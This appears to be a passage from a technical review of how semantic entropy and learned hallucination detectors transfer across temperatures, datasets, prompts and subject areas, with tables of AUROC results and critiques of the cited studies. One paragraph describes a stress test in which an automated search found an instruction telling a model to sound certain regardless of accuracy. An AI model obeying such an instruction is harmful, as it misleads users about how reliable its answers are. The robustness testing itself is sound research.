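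Some researchers get more varied answers by changing the input as well as sampling repeatedly. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study models that answer questions about pictures. Among wrong answers to a set of misleading pictures, semantic entropy at temperature 1 was often low when the model's internal representation of the picture was confident. Adding slight noise to the picture before each sample raised semantic entropy's AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06 for three models on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about images. Song and colleagues rephrase the question instead, and their measure combines these paraphrases with repeated sampling. Its AUROC on SciQ varied by 0.05 across the four temperatures, compared with 0.23 for semantic entropy.

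These methods no longer measure the spread of answers to a fixed input. Their gains show that a model's answer can be stable under resampling but unstable in other ways, which a better entropy estimator would not detect.

### Comparing subjects at one setting

Song and colleagues' main comparison gives semantic entropy an AUROC of 0.579 on TriviaQA and 0.679 on SciQ, but the first figure matches their result at temperature 0.3 and the second their result at 0.7. At 0.7 the AUROC is 0.679 on both datasets, and at 1.0 the two differ by 0.001, so the main comparison doesn't show that the method works better on science than on trivia.

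Using one temperature throughout avoids that mistake, but the comparison can still depend on which temperature is used. In the same sweep, AUROC is 0.03 higher on TriviaQA than on SciQ at a temperature of 0.3, and 0.04 higher on SciQ at 1.4. Either difference could be due to chance. But if AUROC rises faster with temperature on one dataset than on another, the size and even the direction of the gap between them depend on the temperature the researcher chooses.

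Bakman and colleagues used five samples at temperature 0.5 for all their main results. Semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.76 to 0.82 on TriviaQA, 0.69 to 0.75 on Natural Questions and 0.67 to 0.73 on WebQA, another set of short factual questions. They varied the temperature and number of samples only on TriviaQA, so some of the gap between TriviaQA and the other two datasets may come from settings that suit TriviaQA better. Using only five samples would hurt AUROC most on whichever dataset allows the most answers.

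The existing temperature sweeps don't establish that different subjects need different temperatures. Each sweep covers two datasets of factual questions, and the same temperature was best for both datasets. The sweeps better support checking the temperature whenever the model changes. There is a stronger case for adjusting the number of samples to the task, because the shortfall from limited sampling depends on how many meanings the questions allow.

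Whether to tune the settings for each subject depends on the claim being tested. Fixed settings fairly test the claim that semantic entropy needs no labelled data from a new task, since choosing the best temperature for each subject would require labels. Testing the uncertainty interpretation calls for trying a wider range of settings. If semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.55 on a new subject with five samples at temperature 0.3, poor settings are still a likely cause. If the AUROC stays at 0.55 across temperatures from 0.3 to 1.4, with 20 or more samples and clusters that a person has checked, the cause is probably something other than the settings or the clustering.

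## Moving probes, thresholds and combined detectors to new data

Many detection systems contain a part fitted to data, in addition to settings that users choose by hand, such as the temperature and the number of samples. The fitted part may be a probe that predicts semantic entropy without sampling, a threshold for rejecting answers, or a classifier that combines several scores. When such a system does badly on new questions, the fitted part may be the cause, even if semantic entropy ranks the new answers as well as it ranked the original ones.

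### How a semantic entropy probe is trained

Sampling ten answers to a question costs roughly ten times as much as generating one. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Jannik Kossen and colleagues at Oxford tried to avoid that cost by reading semantic entropy from the model's activations. They trained their probes as follows:

1. The model writes one answer to each training question, always choosing the most likely token. The researchers save its hidden state, either just before the answer begins or at the answer's last token.
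2. The model writes ten more answers at temperature 1, from which the researchers calculate discrete semantic entropy.
3. A cutoff γ sorts the questions into a low-entropy group and a high-entropy group.
4. A logistic regression learns to predict the group from the hidden state.

The cutoff is the one that keeps the scores in each group as close as possible to that group's mean:

$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_\gamma \left[\sum_{j:\,SE_j<\gamma}(SE_j-\overline{SE}_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{j:\,SE_j\ge\gamma}(SE_j-\overline{SE}_{\text{high}})^2\right]$$

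A correctness probe uses the same hidden states and the same kind of classifier as a semantic entropy probe, but it is trained on answers labeled right or wrong. Because a semantic entropy probe doesn't need those labels, someone with a new subject could train a new one on unlabeled questions instead of hoping that an old one transfers. Kossen and colleagues used 2,000 training examples for short answers, so a new probe trained on that many would need about 20,000 sampled answers, or ten per example.

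For short answers, the probe predicted whether semantic entropy was high with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95 in the middle and later layers. Its AUROC for predicting wrong answers is a separate measure. A probe could predict semantic entropy very well and still predict wrong answers badly if semantic entropy itself did not predict errors.

### Testing the probes on unseen datasets

Kossen and colleagues used TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ-Open. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the two kinds of probe predicted errors about equally well. Depending on the model, the semantic entropy probe was between 2.0 AUROC points behind and 2.8 points ahead (a point is 0.01). On datasets that the probes had not seen, the semantic entropy probe was ahead for every model:

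| Model | Answers | Advantage in AUROC points (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | short | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | short | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | short | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | short | 7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | one sentence | 2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | one sentence | 6.2 ± 1.9 |

The paper gives two accounts of which data the researchers held out. According to the captions of its layer-by-layer plots, they trained each probe on every dataset except the test dataset. The main text and the appendix instead describe training each probe on a single dataset and testing it on the other three. According to the appendix, this second procedure produced the aggregate results, including the advantages in the table. The TriviaQA result, for example, would then be the average for three probes, one trained on each of SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ-Open.

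Full semantic entropy, which needs no training data, still predicted errors better than either probe on the unseen datasets, as did plain entropy and P(True). The experiment supports semantic entropy as a training target for a detector that needs little compute, but it can't show whether semantic entropy itself generalizes.

Correctness probes may transfer badly because they learn to recognize subjects in which the model does well. Kossen and colleagues also suggest that semantic entropy is easier to read from activations because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on outside facts and sometimes noisy labels. In support of this, they found that probes predicted semantic entropy more accurately than correctness.

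Noisy labels could explain some of the semantic entropy probe's advantage over correctness probes. The correctness probes were trained on word-overlap labels for short answers and on judgments from GPT-4 or GPT-4o for sentences. On Llama 2 70B, the semantic entropy probe's advantage was 7.9 points with the word-overlap labels and only 2.2 with the GPT labels. But answer length and the number of training examples also changed, so this is only weak evidence.

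The shift between datasets was also fairly mild. All four consist of factual questions with short reference answers, and the study left out the arithmetic problems that Farquhar and colleagues included.

### Yes-no questions and added passages

On BioASQ, the probe for Llama 2 7B predicted semantic entropy very accurately, even from the model's early layers. Kossen and colleagues concluded that the likely cause was BioASQ's many yes-no questions, which tend to have low semantic entropy, so a probe could score well just by recognizing such questions.

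Suppose that 30 of 100 questions are yes-no questions and the cutoff between low and high semantic entropy is 1 nat. Ten plain yes-or-no answers have an entropy of at most 0.69 nats, so all 30 questions fall in the low group. Of the 70 open questions, 50 are high and 20 are low. A probe that detects only question type ranks each high-entropy question above the 30 yes-no questions and ties it with the 20 low-entropy open questions. Ties count as half, so the probe's AUROC is (30 + 10)/50 = 0.80, although it has no information about whether the model can answer any of the questions correctly.

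This supports the benchmark-correlate interpretation, because a probe that relied on question type would be no use on a dataset without yes-no questions. Relying on question type may also have helped in the transfer test, since the semantic entropy probe's advantage over the correctness probe was especially large on BioASQ.

The second result comes from the experiment in which supplying the TriviaQA passages raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy and lowered its semantic entropy. The probe's training data contained no passages, but its predictions fell too. Its estimated probability of high entropy was usually around 0.9 without passages, and the whole distribution shifted downward when they were supplied.

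Since the questions stayed the same, this supports the interpretation that both semantic entropy and the probe track the model's uncertainty. However, adding a passage also makes the prompt longer and changes its format, and either could affect the probe's input activations. Irrelevant passages would be a useful control, because they change the prompt in the same ways without supplying the answer.

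The starting accuracy of 26% is also puzzling, because elsewhere in the paper the same model gets 64.8% of TriviaQA questions right with short answers and no passages. The prompts or the marking must have differed. If the no-passage answers were unusually messy, some of the fall in semantic entropy could come from tidier answers.

The two results are compatible because a score can depend on both the information the model has about a question and the number of answers the question allows. The passage experiment holds the number of possible answers fixed by comparing each question with itself, but an AUROC on BioASQ is computed across different questions, so both factors affect it.

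### When a threshold fails and when a ranking fails

Suppose a system rejects every answer with a semantic entropy above 0.8. On trivia, two correct answers score 0.2 and 0.5, and two wrong ones score 1.1 and 1.4, so the system rejects only the wrong answers. On medical questions, every score is 0.7 higher because there are more ways to answer. The correct answers now score 0.9 and 1.2, and the wrong ones 1.8 and 2.1. The AUROC is still 1, but the system rejects all four answers. With a threshold of 1.5, it would again reject only the wrong ones.

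Now suppose that the wrong medical answers score 1.1 and 1.4, as they did on trivia, but the correct ones get the same scores. The old threshold still catches both wrong answers, but it also rejects both correct ones. The AUROC is 0.5, and no other threshold would help, because the ranking itself has failed, rather than just the threshold as in the first case.

The first kind of failure can be extreme for statistics calculated from a model's activations. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested several of these statistics on artificial answers to three kinds of question: multiplication problems, the years of historical events, and how often a word appears in a sequence. Many of the statistics were sensitive to the kind of question. When the researchers scored the different kinds together, a simple normalization to offset this sensitivity raised AUROC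 by as much as 34 points. Differences in scale can therefore lower AUROC substantially, though the study did not concern semantic entropy.

### Setting a threshold on one dataset and using it on another

In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) measured how well thresholds for 19 uncertainty methods transfer. They set each threshold on 500 labeled questions from one dataset and applied it to 1,000 test questions from the same dataset or a different one. For semantic entropy, they drew five samples and used the 2023 estimator, which weights all clusters equally.

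The measure of success was recall, the share of wrong answers that the system flags. For each target recall r* between 0 and 1, they found a threshold that achieved it on the first set of questions, then recorded the recall r that the same threshold gave on the test questions. The average recall error is

$$\text{ARE} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r^*\in\mathcal{R}} |r^* - r|,$$

where 𝓡 is the set of targets, in steps of 0.001. If the error is 0.07, a system meant to catch 80% of wrong answers might catch 73% or 87%. The table shows the results for semantic entropy (SE) and two other methods.

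| Test data | Threshold set on | Llama 3 8B: SE | Plain entropy | P(True) | GPT-4o mini: SE | Plain entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.072 | 0.123 |
| TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 0.065 | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.029 | 0.048 | 0.163 |
| TriviaQA | GSM8K | 0.073 | 0.101 | 0.255 | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.200 |
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.056 |
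| GSM8K | TriviaQA | 0.068 | 0.107 | 0.260 | 0.063 | 0.074 | 0.179 |

Semantic entropy's error never exceeded 0.073, even when a threshold set on trivia was used on mathematics or the reverse. Only three of the other 18 methods stayed below 0.10 throughout: MARS, which the same group developed earlier, and two versions of Eccentricity, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. Small differences in the table mean little. On GPT-4o mini, for example, semantic entropy's threshold worked worse on TriviaQA when it was set on TriviaQA itself than when it was set on either of the other datasets, probably by chance.

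Training on several datasets did not guarantee that a threshold set on one would work on another. LARS, a small network that scores answers from their tokens and token probabilities, was trained on examples from all three datasets. On GPT-4o mini, its error was still 0.289 when a threshold from GSM8K was applied to TriviaQA, and 0.395 when one from TriviaQA was applied to GSM8K.

These results test semantic entropy itself, and they are encouraging for anyone who must choose a threshold before seeing labeled data from a new task. But recall depends only on the scores of the wrong answers. In the second medical example above, the threshold caught every error even though the ranking had failed completely. A random score drawn from the same distribution on every dataset would also have an average recall error near zero. A low recall error shows that the wrong answers' scores have a similar distribution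 on both datasets, but it does not measure how many correct answers the system would reject.

The result may not hold for discrete semantic entropy either. With five samples, the score can take only seven values, so no threshold would meet most recall targets exactly, even on the dataset used to set it.

### Changing the prompt around the question

Bakman and colleagues also kept the TriviaQA and GSM8K questions but changed what surrounded them to test the ranking. They measured it with the prediction rejection ratio, which is based on how much the accuracy of the remaining answers improves as a system rejects the most uncertain ones. The ratio is 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect rejection.

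Adding three earlier questions and answers to the prompt had little effect on most methods, even when the questions came from a different subject. One or two typos also did little harm. Telling the model to sound confident had a larger effect. For Llama 3 8B, the researchers wrote an instruction to avoid hesitation. For GPT-4o mini, they used an automated search for a harmful instruction and found one that told the model to sound certain "regardless of whether the information is actually accurate".

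These instructions lowered performance on various datasets, especially for GPT-4o mini and for methods that use token probabilities, among which the study includes semantic entropy. Methods that only compare the sampled texts were less affected. The discrete version of semantic entropy is one of these methods, so it might also be less affected, but the study did not test it.

The GPT-4o mini result is close to a worst case, because the search tried 15 rounds of changes on 150 TriviaQA questions and kept the instruction that most damaged three other uncertainty methods. Ordinary users are unlikely to write anything like it. Still, an instruction about tone gives the model no new facts, so it resembles coaching, which Cronbach and Meehl warn can change a test score without changing the attribute being measured. If such an instruction changes the ranking, the scores depend partly on how the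 model has been told to answer.

### Errors that no threshold can remove

A threshold can fail even on new questions from the same dataset. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy, a semantic entropy probe and a correctness probe on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The datasets were TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of open-ended medical questions. The study used 1,000 questions from each dataset: 700 for training, 150 for setting the threshold and 150 for testing. It did not test transfer between datasets.

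The study set thresholds to keep the error rate among accepted answers below a target between 5% and 30%, then measured how far the actual rate was from the target. For semantic entropy, the average gap was 8 percentage points on TriviaQA, 11 on BioASQ and 41 on MedicalQA. The MedicalQA figure exaggerates the danger because the models got only 17% to 23% of the questions right, and when a threshold rejected every answer in the test, the study used the error rate of a system that accepts every answer.

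Some of the failures come from consistent errors. On TriviaQA, many of Qwen3 4B's answers had a semantic entropy of zero, and these included both correct and wrong answers. If, for example, 40 of 100 answers score zero and 6 of those 40 are wrong, the strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts all 40. Its error rate is 15%, so a target of 5% is impossible. More calibration data would not help, because the correct and wrong answers in that group have the same score.

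The correctness probe gave many of these tied answers different risk scores, and the wrong ones often scored higher. This suggests that the activations contain information about some consistent errors that the sampled answers do not reveal.

### Combining semantic entropy with other scores

Phillips and colleagues therefore combined semantic entropy with the correctness probe in a second logistic regression. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, this raised AUROC from 0.844 for semantic entropy alone to 0.910. They describe the improvements from combining as consistent across all three datasets, which is too generous in the case of semantic entropy. Adding the probe lowered its AUROC in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset:

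| Model | TriviaQA: SE → combined | BioASQ: SE → combined | MedicalQA: SE → combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 → 0.863 | 0.737 → 0.702 | 0.688 → 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 → 0.910 | 0.717 → 0.722 | 0.648 → 0.681 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 → 0.785 | 0.777 → 0.761 | 0.701 → 0.789 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 → 0.796 | 0.811 → 0.791 | 0.772 → 0.628 |

With only 150 test questions for each combination, most of these changes could be noise, though noise is a less likely explanation for Ministral's fall from 0.772 to 0.628. A likely reason for that fall is that the second regression was trained on the same 700 questions as the correctness probe. The probe's predictions are more accurate on those questions than on new ones, so the regression may give them too much weight. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but expect its effect to be mild. Moving the combination to a new subject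 could make any overweighting more harmful, since the correctness probe is the part that transfers badly.

Larger combinations did better in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026), which tested two Gemini 2.5 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Chauhan et al. fitted classifiers to many uncertainty scores at once and moved them between pairs of related datasets, such as two sets of mathematics problems. The best transferred classifier beat the best single score in 23 of 28 comparisons, tied in 2 and lost in 3. Its AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than that of a classifier fitted to the target dataset. On familiar data, as few as 100 labeled answers were enough for some gain.

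The researchers used the test results to pick the best single score as the baseline, which made it hard to beat, but they also reported whichever of four ways of combining the scores worked best in each condition. They did not test moving a classifier from mathematics to factual questions, or from one language model to another, and they warn that the losses in those cases could be much larger.

Their result offers only indirect evidence about semantic entropy. The classifiers for short answers, which account for 16 of the 28 comparisons, used it as one of about 16 scores. The classifiers for long answers didn't use it, and those for computer code used a version of it with token probabilities, alongside a measure of whether programs behave alike. A combined classifier can transfer well even when one of its inputs does not, if the others compensate.

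### Other learned detectors on new data

The worst result is for detectors that read a model's activations. On data unlike the training set, every detector that Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) analyzed in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* performed close to chance. They also found that the best published performance on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents, came largely from a spurious correlation in the data. After they controlled for it, the leading methods did no better than simple linear probes.

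The detectors that failed were trained on labeled examples, so their failure doesn't count against semantic entropy, which needs no such training. The failure is still a reason for caution about semantic entropy probes, which also use activations, because Kossen and colleagues tested them only on datasets that resemble each other.

In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict the distribution of a model's answers before the model writes one. The network represents each answer as a point in a space of meanings, and the spread of the predicted points is the uncertainty score. It learns from 32 sampled answers per question but does not use clusters or semantic entropy as its target.

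Phillips and colleagues trained these networks on either TriviaQA or an open-ended version of MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, and tested them on the other. Averaged over three models, AUROC was 0.04 lower on TriviaQA and 0.05 lower on MMLU than for networks trained on the target dataset. They call the drop limited, but on MMLU the average fell from 0.64 to 0.59. Guessing scores 0.5, so the networks lost more than a third of their advantage over it.

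The same study ran semantic entropy on both datasets, with 32 samples at temperature 1 and the same judging model. Its average AUROC across seven models was 0.804 on TriviaQA and 0.663 on MMLU. The 0.14 gap is much larger than the loss from moving the networks, and fitting cannot explain it because semantic entropy had no fitted parts. Correctness probes trained on MMLU labels reached 0.679 on MMLU, compared with 0.771 for probes trained and tested on TriviaQA. Errors on MMLU were evidently harder to predict, even for a method trained on examples of them.

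## Comparisons across many tasks and subject areas

A low AUROC on one new task is hard to interpret. Semantic entropy did much worse on MMLU than on TriviaQA, for example, but so did probes trained on MMLU's own labels. The cause is easier to find when a study compares several scores on the same answers. If every score does worse on a task, the task's errors are hard to predict or its labels are poor. If semantic entropy does worse but a cruder comparison of the same samples still predicts errors well, the samples contain information about errors that the clustering or the entropy formula is losing.

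### The comparisons and their settings

The widest comparison is in *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which uses 17 datasets covering question answering, summaries, mathematics, program code, calls to software tools and reading comprehension in several languages. The researchers tested two Llama models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen3 models (8 and 14 billion), with five samples per question at temperature 1. GPT-4o mini labeled each main answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the researchers excluded the abstentions.

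Semantic entropy did badly, with an average AUROC between 0.58 and 0.62, and ranked between 13th and 16th of 17 scores, depending on the model. Of the seven scores designed to use the same five samples, it had the lowest average on every model. It did no better with a larger model, averaging 0.62 on seven of the datasets with a 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.63 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

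Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, tested four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) on 50 questions each from TruthfulQA, Natural Questions and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Cherif drew five samples at temperature 0.7 and labeled answers by automatically comparing them with the reference answers. Semantic entropy ranked fourth of six methods.

Two narrower studies help explain these results. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared SQuAD questions with and without their passages. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) ran many uncertainty methods under one protocol on questions about images, as the LM-Polygraph benchmark had done for text. They tested 12 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, drew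 ten samples at temperature 1 and had GPT-4o label the answers. Semantic entropy tied for second place among 12 scores.

The table compares semantic entropy with two simpler kinds of score. The agreement score compares the sampled answers without sorting them into strict clusters. It is word overlap in OpenHalDet, overlap of claims in HalluScan, variation in the answers' embeddings (numerical representations) in the passage test, and kernel language entropy, explained below, for images. The score in the last column uses only one answer. It is perplexity in OpenHalDet, the model's rating of its own answer in HalluScan, average token probability in the passage test, and the highest token entropy for images. The medical rows average the results of Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, whose study of thresholds also covered TriviaQA.

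| Test | Task | Semantic entropy | Agreement score | One-answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHalDet | TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| OpenHalDet | eight question sets, including TriviaQA | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| OpenHalDet | answers from retrieved documents | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| OpenHalDet | one-sentence summaries | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| OpenHalDet | mathematical word problems | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
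| OpenHalDet | problems applying theorems | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| OpenHalDet | Python code | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| OpenHalDet | tool calls | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| OpenHalDet | multilingual multiple choice | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| HalluScan | TruthfulQA | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| HalluScan | ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| HalluScan | all three datasets pooled | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Passages | TriviaQA, no passage | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
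| Passages | SQuAD, no passage | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Passages | SQuAD with passage | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Medicine | TriviaQA, for comparison | 0.83 | – | – |
| Medicine | BioASQ | 0.76 | – | – |
| Medicine | MedicalQA | 0.70 | – | – |
| Images | ScienceQA, multiple choice | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Images | MMMU, multiple choice | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Images | MM-Vet, short free answers | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
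| Images | FSVQA, one-sentence answers | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Images | long answers, two sets | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

Rows from different studies are hard to compare. For Qwen3 14B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy's AUROC is 0.82 in Tong and colleagues' results but 0.71 in Li and colleagues' results. The model and subject are the same, so the gap must come from differences in the prompts, samples, clustering or labels.

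Li and colleagues used RoBERTa as the entailment model because the usual DeBERTa model wouldn't run in their software environment. They note that the change affects only the entailment step, but Hoche and colleagues' encoder showed that this step can matter a great deal. *OpenHalDet* also doesn't mention adding the question to each answer before the comparison, which Farquhar and colleagues did. It excludes abstentions, whereas some earlier studies counted refusals as errors.

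### Scores that pointed the wrong way

Cherif's AUROCs for semantic entropy in the table are below 0.5 on ARC-Challenge and on the pooled data, so correct answers tended to have higher entropy than wrong ones. Cherif reversed the score for all three datasets and reports a pooled AUROC of 0.527. The table gives the figures before this reversal, because a user without labels could not know that the score needed reversing.

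Cherif attributes the reversal to small models repeating common misconceptions when they are wrong but phrasing correct answers in many different ways. If so, the effect should be strongest on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions. But on that benchmark, higher original scores did tend to go with wrong answers, at 0.55, and reversing the score made its predictions worse. The reversed result on ARC-Challenge rests on only five wrong answers, all from one model.

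Pooling the datasets explains much of the rest. The models got 93% of TruthfulQA questions wrong, 74% of Natural Questions and 2.5% of ARC-Challenge. That makes about 339 wrong and 261 correct answers. Pairing each wrong answer with each correct one gives 88,479 pairs, and only 13% of them compare answers from the same dataset. Three quarters of the correct answers come from ARC-Challenge, so the pooled AUROC mostly reflects whether ARC-Challenge answers varied more than the others. The 0.47 is therefore not evidence that small models are more consistent when they are wrong.

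Li and colleagues also say they apply one rule for the direction of scores to all methods, so that the results measure how well a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The rule evidently reverses any score with an AUROC below 0.5, because none of their roughly 1,150 AUROCs for individual datasets is that low, although many of the methods perform close to chance.

These reversals inflate low figures, especially on small datasets. The tests used a fifth of each dataset, which is about 33 of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If a third of the answers were wrong, a random score would average an AUROC of about 0.59 after such reversals. Semantic entropy's four HumanEval figures range from 0.55 to 0.74, so they are only weak evidence that it predicts errors there.

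### Mathematics, where the cruder scores hold up

The clearest drop specific to semantic entropy was on mathematical word problems, where it averaged 0.56, compared with 0.74 for word overlap between the same samples. On the two Llama models it scored 0.51 and 0.52, no better than guessing.

The subject area can't be the reason for the low scores, because one of the two datasets, SVAMP, was among the original five in the *Nature* paper. On SVAMP, Ciosek and colleagues got 0.86 from discrete semantic entropy with five samples, while Li and colleagues averaged 0.59. Li and colleagues prompt the model to think step by step, so each sample is a worked solution with the answer at the end.

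SelfCheckGPT-NLI, another score in the same benchmark, uses the same five samples and the same RoBERTa entailment model. For each sentence in the main answer, it averages the probability that a sample contradicts the sentence, then takes the highest average as the score. It reached 0.81 and 0.77 on the Llama models. The samples and the entailment model therefore contained plenty of information about errors that semantic entropy did not capture.

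Strict clustering is a likely cause, because two worked solutions with different steps will rarely entail each other in full. Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026) point out in *SelfCheck-Eval* that solutions can share most of their reasoning and end in different answers, or take different routes to the same answer. If the five solutions to every question end up in separate clusters, discrete semantic entropy is always ln 5, whether the answer is right or wrong, and the AUROC is 0.5.

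The weighting may also be at fault. Li and colleagues weight each sample by its sequence likelihood, and they don't mention correcting for length. If two 100-token solutions have different meanings and total log-probabilities of −40 and −50, weighting by total probability makes the first count e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much as the second, and the entropy is 0.0005 nats. With the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which Farquhar and colleagues used, the ratio is e⁰·¹, or about 1.11, and the entropy is 0.69 nats. Without the correction, long answers could get scores near zero however much their meanings differ.

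Both problems come from long solutions and could arise in any subject. Pishehvar and colleagues, who extract the final answer before clustering, reached 0.87 on GSM8K, the other dataset in this group.

In mathematics, whether two solutions count as having the same meaning also depends on the labels. Muhammed and colleagues had people check GPT-4o's solutions to 998 problems from a competition for American high-school students. They labeled 38 solutions as minor inaccuracies because the final answer was right but the reasoning contained a slip. Clustering by final answer would treat such a solution as identical to a flawless one, which is fine for someone who needs only the answer but not for someone grading the reasoning.

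Tool calls, in which the model has to choose a function and fill in its arguments, are a less clear case. Two outputs mean the same if they would make the same call. Perplexity predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.77, and MIND, a probe trained on correctness labels, reached 0.89. Semantic entropy reached 0.60 and word overlap 0.64. Because word overlap did only slightly better, most of semantic entropy's shortfall compared with perplexity seems to come from relying on a few samples, and little from the clustering.

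### Questions with supporting passages

The original tests left out the source passages, which a system that looks up documents would include. Tong and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on 500 SQuAD questions with and without the passages. Supplying the passage lowered semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.766 to 0.614 for Llama and from 0.669 to 0.533 for Qwen. Li and colleagues report similarly low averages on two datasets with passages, 0.61 for SQuAD and 0.59 for CoQA.

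A different mix of errors could explain this. But the embedding-based score did slightly better with the passage than without it, rising from 0.73 to 0.76 for Llama and from 0.63 to 0.70 for Qwen, so the remaining errors were still detectable from the answers.

Tong and colleagues then changed the clustering. Their method merges identical answers, then answers with very similar embeddings, and uses the entailment model only for the rest. It also rechecks borderline pairs. This raised semantic entropy's score on the questions with passages to 0.730 for Llama and 0.706 for Qwen, but raised it by only about 0.03 on the questions without passages. The drop caused by the passage therefore shrank from 0.15 to 0.07 for Llama and disappeared for Qwen.

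That is good evidence that clustering caused much of the fall. Tong and colleagues attribute the low AUROCs to the rarity of errors when the passage is available, but rarity alone makes an AUROC noisier without lowering it. Judging by their F1 scores, at most about 37 of Qwen's 500 answers were wrong, so an AUROC near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.05. The new clustering also has several thresholds, which are worth checking on questions from another source.

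### Summaries and code, where everything struggles

Semantic entropy's lowest average in the OpenHalDet rows is 0.53, for one-sentence summaries of news articles. No method did well on these summaries; the best single result across all methods and all four models was 0.70, and MIND, the trained probe, averaged 0.64.

Even a detector trained on labeled summaries does this badly, so the labels may well be unreliable. The judge compares the model's summary with a reference summary, but two accurate summaries of the same article can include different facts. This variation also undermines semantic entropy directly, because five summaries with different emphases would form five clusters, even though all of them could be faithful to the article.

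Two programs have the same meaning if they behave alike on every input, even if their code looks different. One function might sort a list and return the last item, while another loops through the list and keeps the largest item so far. Both return the maximum, but an entailment model trained on English sentences can't reliably detect this. Dai and colleagues instead group programs by behaviour. This requires choosing test inputs, and two functions that agree on all of them may still differ on one that was left out, such as an empty list.

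Li and colleagues clustered programs with the same entailment model that they used for ordinary text. GPT-4o mini labelled the programs by comparing them with reference solutions, although both code datasets include tests that could have checked whether the programs were correct. Semantic entropy, perplexity and MIND each averaged 0.61 on code. Perplexity and MIND don't use clusters, so poor clustering can't explain their low scores. Better labels might raise all three scores. Until someone runs the tests and clusters the programs by behaviour on these datasets, the 0.61 is weak evidence of how well semantic entropy works for code.

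### Medicine

In medicine, the right way to group answers depends on what the user will do with them. Suppose that of ten sampled answers to a case description, four diagnose deep vein thrombosis, three pulmonary embolism and three muscle strain. Clustering them by diagnosis gives a semantic entropy of 1.09 nats. Doctors normally treat both thrombosis and embolism with drugs that prevent clotting, so clustering by treatment gives groups of seven and three and an entropy of 0.61 nats. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe such a drug may prefer the entropy over treatments, but one deciding which scan to order needs the entropy over diagnoses.

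The correctness labels and the clusters have to use the same rule for deciding whether two answers match. If the clustering treats "pulmonary embolism" and "deep vein thrombosis" as the same answer but the judge accepts only "pulmonary embolism", a model that consistently answers "deep vein thrombosis" will look confidently wrong.

Softer measures of similarity don't remove the problem. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, object that strict clusters force a yes-or-no decision on answers that may differ only subtly in diagnosis, treatment or risk, so they let an answer belong partly to several groups. They also warn that embeddings can rate contradictory statements as similar because they share a topic. Merging "raise the dose" with "lower the dose" would be dangerous, so they combine embeddings with an entailment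 model.

In tests by Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, semantic entropy's average AUROC was 0.13 lower on MedicalQA than on TriviaQA. The gap was about as wide when they added their correctness probe, with averages of 0.69 on MedicalQA and 0.84 on TriviaQA. This suggests that the medical errors were harder to predict with either method, or that their labels were noisier. The models answered so few MedicalQA questions correctly that each AUROC on that dataset depends on about 35 correct answers or fewer.

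### Languages other than English

Li and colleagues tested semantic entropy on Belebele, a set of reading-comprehension questions in many languages. Semantic entropy scored 0.65 and 0.76 on the Llama models but 0.52 and 0.56 on the Qwen models.

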